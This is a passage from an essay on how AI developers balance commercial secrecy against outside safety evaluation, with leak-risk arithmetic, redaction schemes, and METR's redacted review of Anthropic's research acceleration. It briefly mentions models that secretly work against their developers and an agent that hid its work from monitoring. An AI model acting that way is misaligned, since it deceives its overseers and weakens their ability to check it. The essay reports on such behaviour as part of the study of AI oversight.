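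How long the secret lasts matters even more. If a developer keeps a model internal for a year and rivals have no other source, the 1% group, leaking at the same daily rate, adds 7.3 days. That is 16 times as much as over 90 days, because the outsiders have more time to leak and the rival has more time to benefit. If existing channels leak at about 1% a day, the group adds only 0.9 days over the year, since rivals would almost certainly have found out anyway. The estimate for a model that stays internal for a long time therefore depends heavily on whether rivals really would learn the secret without the group.

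One leak can also reach several rivals. If four rivals hear the news and each takes different customers, the harm is four times what one rival would cause. The harm is smaller if they compete for the same customers, or if the outsider only talked to a friend at one company.

A day's lead may also become more valuable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's registration filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If that is right, a lead of a few weeks could affect more than the sales made in those weeks.

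If we take the developer's side on all these points, assuming a 20% chance of a leak, no baseline leakage, four rivals and twice the loss per day, the expected harm over 90 days is about $45 million. That is 300 times the first estimate and about six hours of Anthropic's revenue.

### Six outsiders and 5,300 employees

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If the whole 60% baseline came from Anthropic's staff, and each of METR's six embedded staff were as likely to leak as an average employee, the six would together have a 0.1% chance of leaking over 90 days and would add 37 minutes to a rival's head start.

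This comparison understates the risk that outsiders add when few employees know the fact. If only 500 people at the company know it, six outsiders have a 1.1% chance of leaking it and add 0.27 days. If only 100 know, the six have a 5.3% chance and add 1.4 days. A developer that cites the risk from outsiders should therefore be able to say how many of its own people already know the fact. Thousands of employees may know that a model exists if staff use it every day.

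The physicist David Robert Grimes used the same idea to study whether large conspiracies could stay secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), the probability that a secret comes out within *t* years is

P = 1 − e^(−tφ), with φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

where *N* people know it and each has a chance *p* of exposing it in a year. Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals. For PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, it came to about four in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same figure. For faulty forensic work at the FBI it was about 245 in a million.

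With the FBI figure, 5,300 people would have a 16% chance of exposing a secret within 90 days, and six people a 0.04% chance. With the PRISM figure, the chance for 5,300 people falls to 0.5%. These rates are a poor guide to AI companies. Grimes set them low on purpose by counting everyone who might have known. The scandals also came out because someone decided to expose wrongdoing to the public, which is much harder than mentioning a new model to a friend over dinner, as an engineer might.

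The formula also caps the chance of exposure within 90 days at 22%, however many people know, because φ can't exceed 1. That cap doesn't suit this case, and adding up each person's leak rate, as in the calculation for the six METR staff, avoids it. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes a different problem. The original formula holds only while the number of people who know stays the same, and when the number grows, the rates have to be added up day by day. At an AI company, the number of people who know grows a great deal before release, so the risk from employees is highest late in the period, when outside testers usually arrive.

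### The case for giving outsiders the same models

The harm has to be weighed against what the access achieves. *Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026), posted on an internet forum on 1 July 2026, makes the most ambitious argument for access. It argues that outside safety researchers, auditors and others trying to make AI go well should be able to use the same models as the developers' own staff, mainly to speed up their work. Nardo expects these outsiders to have billions of dollars to spend on AI labour, and thinks equal access might be worth more than having ten times as many of them.

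The people Nardo has in mind include evaluators, forecasters, grantmakers, academic groups and engineers who build safety tools. Nardo leaves out the general public, governments and the staff of competing developers. Nardo also allows that three to five organisations might account for most of the benefit.

Nardo expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. This lag matters little while AI improves slowly, but more and more if progress keeps accelerating. The table gives Nardo's projections of how many times faster each model would make software research. The last two columns divide the first speed-up by the others.

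| Date | Best internal model | Model 3 months older | Model 6 months older | Gap at 3 months | Gap at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | 2× | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.9× |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× | 9× | 25× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× | 20× | 189× |

In June 2028, a researcher with a three-month-old model would work at about 70% of an insider's speed. Eleven months later, the same delay would leave the researcher at 5%. Nardo summarises the trend as a gap that grows from 2× to 60×.

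Nardo warns that the table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders will often do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up programming. The model that produced the numbers, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has more serious problems. It starts from the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, projects when AI will take over all of a company's coding, and then estimates how fast AI would improve itself. Only some of its inputs rest on data, and its creators call the rest intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the creators, trusts its results on the speed of the later stages less than its dates for automated coding, and the largest gaps in Nardo's table come from those later stages.

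The table also describes a fast scenario that goes from automated coding to superintelligence in eleven months. Eli Lifland, another of the model's creators, gave a 30% chance of the transition taking less than a year. The same forecasters also pushed back their estimate for full coding automation by three to five years during 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then brought it forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

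METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that a single input to the AI Futures Model, which controls whether progress on longer tasks keeps accelerating, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note puts the actual speed-up in January 2026 at somewhere between 1.33× and 2×. In its simpler model, people still do everything that AI can't, so if AI handles a fraction *f* of the work, the speed-up in labour is

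1/(1 − f).

Automating half the work doubles the speed. By the same arithmetic, an 84-fold speed-up requires AI to do 98.8% of the work, and a 1,700-fold speed-up 99.94%, so a few tasks that are hard to automate would prevent either. But in METR's model, AI automates more than 99% of AI research by about 2032, even with deliberately cautious assumptions. Such tasks are therefore a reason to doubt Nardo's dates more than the claim that the gap will grow.

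Faster research may not lead to faster progress on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even allowing for companies' plans to use AI in the research. If the hard part is deciding what to study, an outsider with a much better model may mostly produce more research on the wrong questions.

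Some of the benefit of better access does not depend on forecasts. Nardo expected the safeguards on public models to be a minor obstacle. A commenter who works on controlling AI systems replied that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been a huge issue for that research, and that those on Anthropic's Fable model blocked a wider range of it. Better access would let these researchers do work they otherwise could not.

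Another commenter argued that most good safety work will happen outside whichever company is leading when it matters most, because most companies won't be in the lead. A safety researcher at a trailing developer could leave for an outside group with access to the leader's model. The leader might not welcome this, since it worries about people who have just left a rival.

The same commenter thought that outside access need not add much risk if the outsiders with access numbered, say, a fifth of the employees with access. In the head-start model, if each outsider is as likely to leak as each employee, a group that size has a 17% chance of leaking and adds 4.3 days. The claim therefore holds only if outsiders are more careful than employees or see less than they do, as they would with prompt-only access.

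### Where harm equals benefit

To find the highest leak rate worth accepting, let *B* be the value of the access and *q* the chance that the outsiders leak. When *q* is small, they add about *q* × *D* days to the rival's head start, where *D* is the number of days that one leak gains. Harm equals benefit when

q × D × a × L = B, which gives q = B/(D × a × L).

Suppose 20 outside researchers each cost $300,000 a year, or about $1.5 million altogether for 90 days. A model that makes them 1.4 times as productive, the smallest gap in Nardo's projections, is worth 40% of that, or $600,000. With a 60% baseline *D* is 25, so

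q = $600,000/(25 × 0.3 × $2 million) = 4%.

On these numbers, the developer should admit a group with a 1% chance of leaking and turn away one with a 20% chance. METR's record of about a dozen partnerships without a known leak is too short to show whether an evaluator's chance of leaking is above or below 4%.

If the access makes the researchers nine times as productive and nothing else changes, the benefit rises to about $12 million and the break-even leak rate to roughly two in three. But in a world where a three-month-old model is nearly useless by comparison, a rival's head start would probably be worth far more too. If *L* grows in proportion to *B*, the break-even rate stays at 4%. An argument for access that uses Nardo's projections therefore has to count the greater harm from a leak as well, although learning about a model doesn't give a rival the model itself.

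The value of *B* is the weakest part of the calculation because it prices safety research at its cost and leaves out the harm it might prevent. The benefit could far exceed $600,000 if early access led researchers to a flaw like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, or be close to zero if they only repeated tests the developer had already run.

Much of the benefit would also go to people other than the developer, while the developer would bear nearly all of the commercial harm. If the developer counted only a quarter of the $600,000 as its own gain, its break-even rate would be 1%. It would then refuse a group with a 3% chance of leaking, even though the total benefit of admitting that group exceeds the expected harm.

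## Deciding what to share, delay or redact

The break-even leak rate applies to a single yes-or-no decision about access. A developer can also share some facts with a researcher and withhold others, or share everything and restrict what the researcher publishes. It can then avoid much of the commercial harm without refusing access, but it has to decide fact by fact.

### A restriction for each fact

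The researcher first states the safety question and lists the facts needed to answer it. The developer then explains how a rival could use each fact, and the two sides agree on the mildest restriction that would prevent that use. The developer can withhold anything that isn't on the list.

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether an unreleased model behaves better when it recognises that someone is testing it. The researcher needs to send prompts and read the answers, and perhaps the model's reasoning, but does not need the launch date, price or training data. The developer can withhold those details, grant access under a confidentiality agreement, and let the researcher publish when the model comes out.

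| Information | What the researcher sees | What the public gets | The restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model exists | The model, in confidence | Nothing at first | When anyone makes it public |
| Release date | Nothing | The date | At release |
| Capability result | The full result | The full result, after a delay | At release or on a fixed date, whichever is first |
| Pace of research | The underlying figures, if the researcher is assessing pace | The conclusion and a range | When newer figures replace the old ones |
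| Training method | Nothing, unless the safety question depends on it | Any safety problem the method caused | At a yearly review |

A developer can withhold the release date with almost no effect on a safety researcher's work, but a carelessly written contract can reveal it. If access runs "until launch" and the developer asks the researcher to finish by Friday, the researcher can infer the launch date. A fixed term of, say, 60 days that continues past the launch avoids this.

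Delaying capability results until the model is on sale makes sense because rivals can then test it themselves. The public still gets the whole result eventually. But a delay keeps the result from people who could have acted on it sooner, so it is a poor choice when the result shows that the model is already endangering someone. In that case, the researcher should be free to tell the people at risk, or a government body, immediately.

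Developers can often report the pace of research as a range. Knowing that a competitor is improving exactly 1.9 times as fast as before would help a rival plan its budget, but a legislator mainly needs to know whether the figure is nearer one or three. The range is no longer useful if it is too wide to answer the safety question.

Training methods are the best candidates for withholding, since a rival could use one in its next model and most safety researchers can work without seeing it, though some can't. Apollo Research, for example, is checking whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, which it could hardly do without seeing how the rewards worked. In such cases, the evaluator can read the method on the developer's own machines and publish only whether it caused the problem.

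### End dates and a referee

Every restriction needs a date on which it lapses unless the developer renews it. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 May and asks a researcher to hold back a result "until release or 30 June, whichever comes first". If the launch slips to September, the developer has to request an extension before 30 June and explain why a rival could still use the result. Without the second date, the researcher would have to keep asking for permission to publish, and may be reluctant to ask if they hope to be invited to do another evaluation.

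Secrecy about training methods has no natural end date, but a yearly review at least makes the developer check whether its rivals have found or published an equally good method.

A third party should settle disagreements between the developer and the evaluator over what to disclose, because the developer benefits from hiding bad news and the evaluator benefits from publishing a striking finding. This referee could be a retired judge with a technical adviser, or a public body such as the British AI Security Institute, which already tests unreleased models. The two sides should choose the referee before the work starts, because once a dispute begins, each will look for someone sympathetic.

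The process can be short. The developer has ten working days to mark passages it wants cut from the evaluator's draft and give a reason for each. The evaluator accepts each cut or suggests other wording. If the two still disagree, the referee reads the passage in confidence and decides within a week whether to publish it, delay it, replace it with a range or remove it.

By the head-start estimate, one careful referee adds very little risk of a leak, though a developer might still object to adding another reader. A more serious objection is that the referee may not understand what a rival could do with a technical detail, and nobody can take back a published training method. The referee should therefore prefer a delay in doubtful cases involving know-how, since the developer can still publish later.

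### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest test of these choices so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's small team spent eleven weeks on it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area of training, test scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

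Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's records and staff. That was probably the right choice for a question about the pace of research, because trying a model for a week would have taught METR little about how quickly Anthropic had built it.

METR's main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's index of test scores. The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other developers do.

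Readers can examine and dispute all of that, but not the evidence that persuaded METR most, because Anthropic removed most of it. METR's published table of what it could and could not discuss, together with notes in the text, covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, but they can't judge how good that evidence is.

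METR found nothing that would clearly stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year, which may be the most alarming finding in the assessment. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A rival might well learn something from that analysis, such as which shortage Anthropic had found a way around. But Anthropic could have let METR publish a rating of each possible bottleneck as likely or unlikely to matter within a year, without the figures behind it. If even the ratings would have helped a rival, a referee could have confirmed that.

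Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on new models, defended the cuts. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

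### A dispute that a range could help settle

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more computing power to test them, and part of the speed-up then comes from the extra computing power.

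Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI, and compute means computing power for research. If AI doubles the labour and the company also doubles its compute, progress doubles. With the old amount of compute, progress would have risen by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46, so AI labour alone accounts for 46% of the increase.

If the company had raised its compute by only 20%, progress would have been multiplied by 1.2^0.45, or 1.09, and labour would have had to supply the remaining factor of 1.84. If AI supplied all of that, its share would be 84%, close to METR's guess.

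An outsider who knew roughly how much Anthropic's research compute had grown could tell which of these cases was nearer the truth. Anthropic treats compute information as commercially sensitive, and the exact figure may deserve protection. Saying that it had grown "by less than a quarter" or "by more than double" would give rivals much less information and still narrow the disagreement, though people could still argue about whether compute that a company buys because of AI should count as AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns compute for experiments.

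### Had AI doubled the speed of research?

Anthropic's August report shows how a short public conclusion can mislead even when it is defensible. The public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

The private version gave a central estimate just under two and allowed that the true factor might be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

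METR was right about the wording. Suppose a company's best estimate is 1.95 and its uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true factor is above two is then about 43%. "Less than two" is more likely true than false, but a reader wouldn't guess that the odds were nearly even. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the chance that its true factor was above two was probably smaller than in this example, though evidently not small enough to dismiss.

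The difference matters because developers attach safety measures to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Anyone publishing a range should therefore avoid ending it exactly at a value that a safety decision depends on. "Between 1.5 and 2.5" would have been less precise than the private estimate and more informative than the public one, and it is hard to see how a rival could have used the extra information.

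METR published that review 113 days after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, the models improved as much in that time as they once would have in seven and a half months. Faster research makes both commercial secrets and safety findings outdated sooner, so a delay that was reasonable in 2024 may now be too long.

Anthropic also cut a whole incident from the material it published. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic asked a Claude model to review its assessment of Claude models, then published the review. According to the review, the missing incident was among the most informative about whether the models behave as intended, and Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. A company's own model is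 a questionable choice of independent reviewer, and the review took 24 minutes, but the suggestion is good. A developer can often describe what a model did and how staff caught it without naming the project or system involved.

### The request from the British Parliament

Liam Byrne's first letter to Anthropic, dated 27 November 2026, gave the company a week to send the House of Commons committee the complete METR report. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Byrne said the company could instead explain each cut.

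Anthropic did neither. In the company's refusal of 4 December, White gave commercial sensitivity as the reason for all the redactions. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious. White also conceded, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess, but gave no date for the next assessment.

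Byrne then gave Anthropic until 11 December to send a confidential copy instead, arguing that the committee needs evidence to judge the risks to the country. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. This criticism may be unfair to a company that voluntarily gave METR access, but refusing without itemised reasons encourages that suspicion.

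Sending the committee the full report would carry some risk, because members could share it with their staff, parties or constituents, and they have no contract with Anthropic that prevents this. Anthropic could instead let two or three members read the redacted passages, except those on training methods, at its London office without taking copies. A technical adviser bound by confidentiality could help them. The committee could then say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, which is the main thing outsiders can't now check.

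Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all. But he wanted the US Congress to see the full version, and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Under a subpoena, a developer would no longer choose how to restrict access, so it has some reason to offer supervised reading first.

### Earlier reviews

Anthropic had previously redacted less. When METR reviewed the company's first pilot risk report in October 2025, Anthropic showed it drafts with and without the redactions, and METR commented on the redaction decisions in its published review. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR also discussed the redactions and judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

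Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of its February 2026 report on automated research but left them in the version that METR read. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems with the sample size and how the company had asked its questions. Anthropic then gave METR a confidential supplement with the survey questions and details of how it had followed up with participants, and METR wrote an updated review. In October, Anthropic did not use its right to redact or veto METR's review of another section.

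In the earlier reviews, METR was commenting on an argument that Anthropic had written for publication, so most of the evidence was already public or about to be. In November, METR built its own argument from raw internal data, which included more know-how, so the heavier redactions don't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. The earlier cases show that Anthropic can accept few redactions when the subject is a model's behaviour, but not that it could have published its pretraining measurements without competitive harm.

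Someone who doubted METR's criticism of the staff survey could read Anthropic's report and judge whether METR was too strict, but nobody outside the two organisations can do that for the bottleneck analysis.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

METR saw the evidence and published its conclusions without exposing secrets, so a developer might argue that confidential access is enough. Cotra disagrees, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because everyone knows what correct accounts look like, but safety claims about AI are too vague to check this way. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

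Cotra gives three reasons for publishing details about safety work. First, companies need to know what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to try it on their own models, and they learn this mainly from public documents because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Second, scientists outside the companies could contribute, and they gain much less than employees do from going faster. Third, readers who can see an evaluator's evidence can tell whether the evaluator is competent and whether it is too friendly to the company.

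The first reason conflicts with the developers' argument, because Cotra wants rivals to learn from published evidence and Anthropic's redactions are meant to prevent that. Whether this learning is good depends on what the rivals learn. If a developer publishes how its monitoring caught an agent hiding its work, a rival that copies the method becomes safer and probably gains little commercially. But publishing how it improved pretraining would give the rival a stronger model sooner. Cotra, who is worried about the pace of development, would presumably not welcome that either.

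Evidence about the pace of research is harder to classify. The public can learn from a growth rate how little time it may have, but the same figure may lead a rival to spend more. Cotra's other two reasons matter most here. Tadepalli's challenge came from outside both organisations within a month of publication and relied on what METR had been able to publish. With the redacted evidence, Tadepalli might have made a stronger case or dropped the challenge.

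Cotra accepts that investigators will have to redact some intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack includes the investigators' methods but not their prompts or code, and Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could. Whether readers can still do this is a useful standard for judging a redaction. The November assessment did not meet it, as METR more or less acknowledged.

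The developers' best argument for redaction is that they would show evaluators less if evaluators could publish more. Anthropic might not have shown METR its forecasts for a future model if METR had been free to publish them. This is probably true, and it is a good reason to accept some redactions in return for deep access. But it doesn't justify making the redactions permanent, or preventing a second independent group from reading the same evidence in confidence and saying whether it agrees with METR.

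### Trade secrets in Californian and European law

American law generally protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unpublished test score could qualify, but not after the developer announces it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety documents about their models. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their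 models. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

The rule on redactions covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. It doesn't directly apply to METR's assessment, which is METR's own document, but White's single sentence of explanation would look weak by that standard. The law requires developers to justify redactions but doesn't provide for anyone to check the justification before publication, and a developer can describe a redaction as "trade secrets relating to training" and reveal almost nothing.

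In the European Union, developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries. The EU's AI Office receives the fuller documents, and the AI Act requires the office to protect trade secrets. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

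Both systems therefore accept commercial sensitivity as a reason to limit publication, but still have officials receive information in confidence. Neither gives outside researchers a general right to see an unreleased model. But a developer that already sends confidential risk information to officials in Sacramento and Brussels can't easily argue that confidential sharing is impossible in principle.

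### Signs that a claim is too broad

A claim of sensitivity is suspect if the developer can't say what a rival would do with the information. "It could accelerate other developers" is too general, since a developer can say it about a staff survey as easily as about a training recipe. If the developer can't be more specific even to a referee or researcher bound by confidentiality, it probably hasn't worked out what the harm would be.

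A restriction with no end date is also a bad sign. White's letter gives no date for releasing any of the redacted evidence, though some of it may already be losing its value. Anthropic published its pretraining curve on the day White wrote the letter. If any of the evidence Anthropic had cut from METR's report was of the same kind, the reason for cutting it may have lapsed that day. A list of redactions with an end date for each would have made this easy to check.

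A developer goes too far when it tries to withhold conclusions as well as evidence. A rival can't build anything from the sentence "the company's monitoring missed most of the attacks we tried", while the logs of those attacks might be useful to a hacker. Anthropic did well on this point in November, since METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, including unwelcome ones. Some conclusions may still need a delay, such as "the new model can do an accountant's job", which is also a capability result that could move share prices.

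A developer may already have shared information about an unreleased model's capabilities with its business partners, as Anthropic did when it shared Claude Mythos Preview with Google and others. Anthropic could not then reasonably have said that the model's abilities were too sensitive for anyone outside the company to see, though it could still have had reasons to refuse a particular safety researcher, such as poor security or a job offer from a competitor. A developer in this position should offer the researcher the same terms as its partners or explain why the researcher poses a greater risk.
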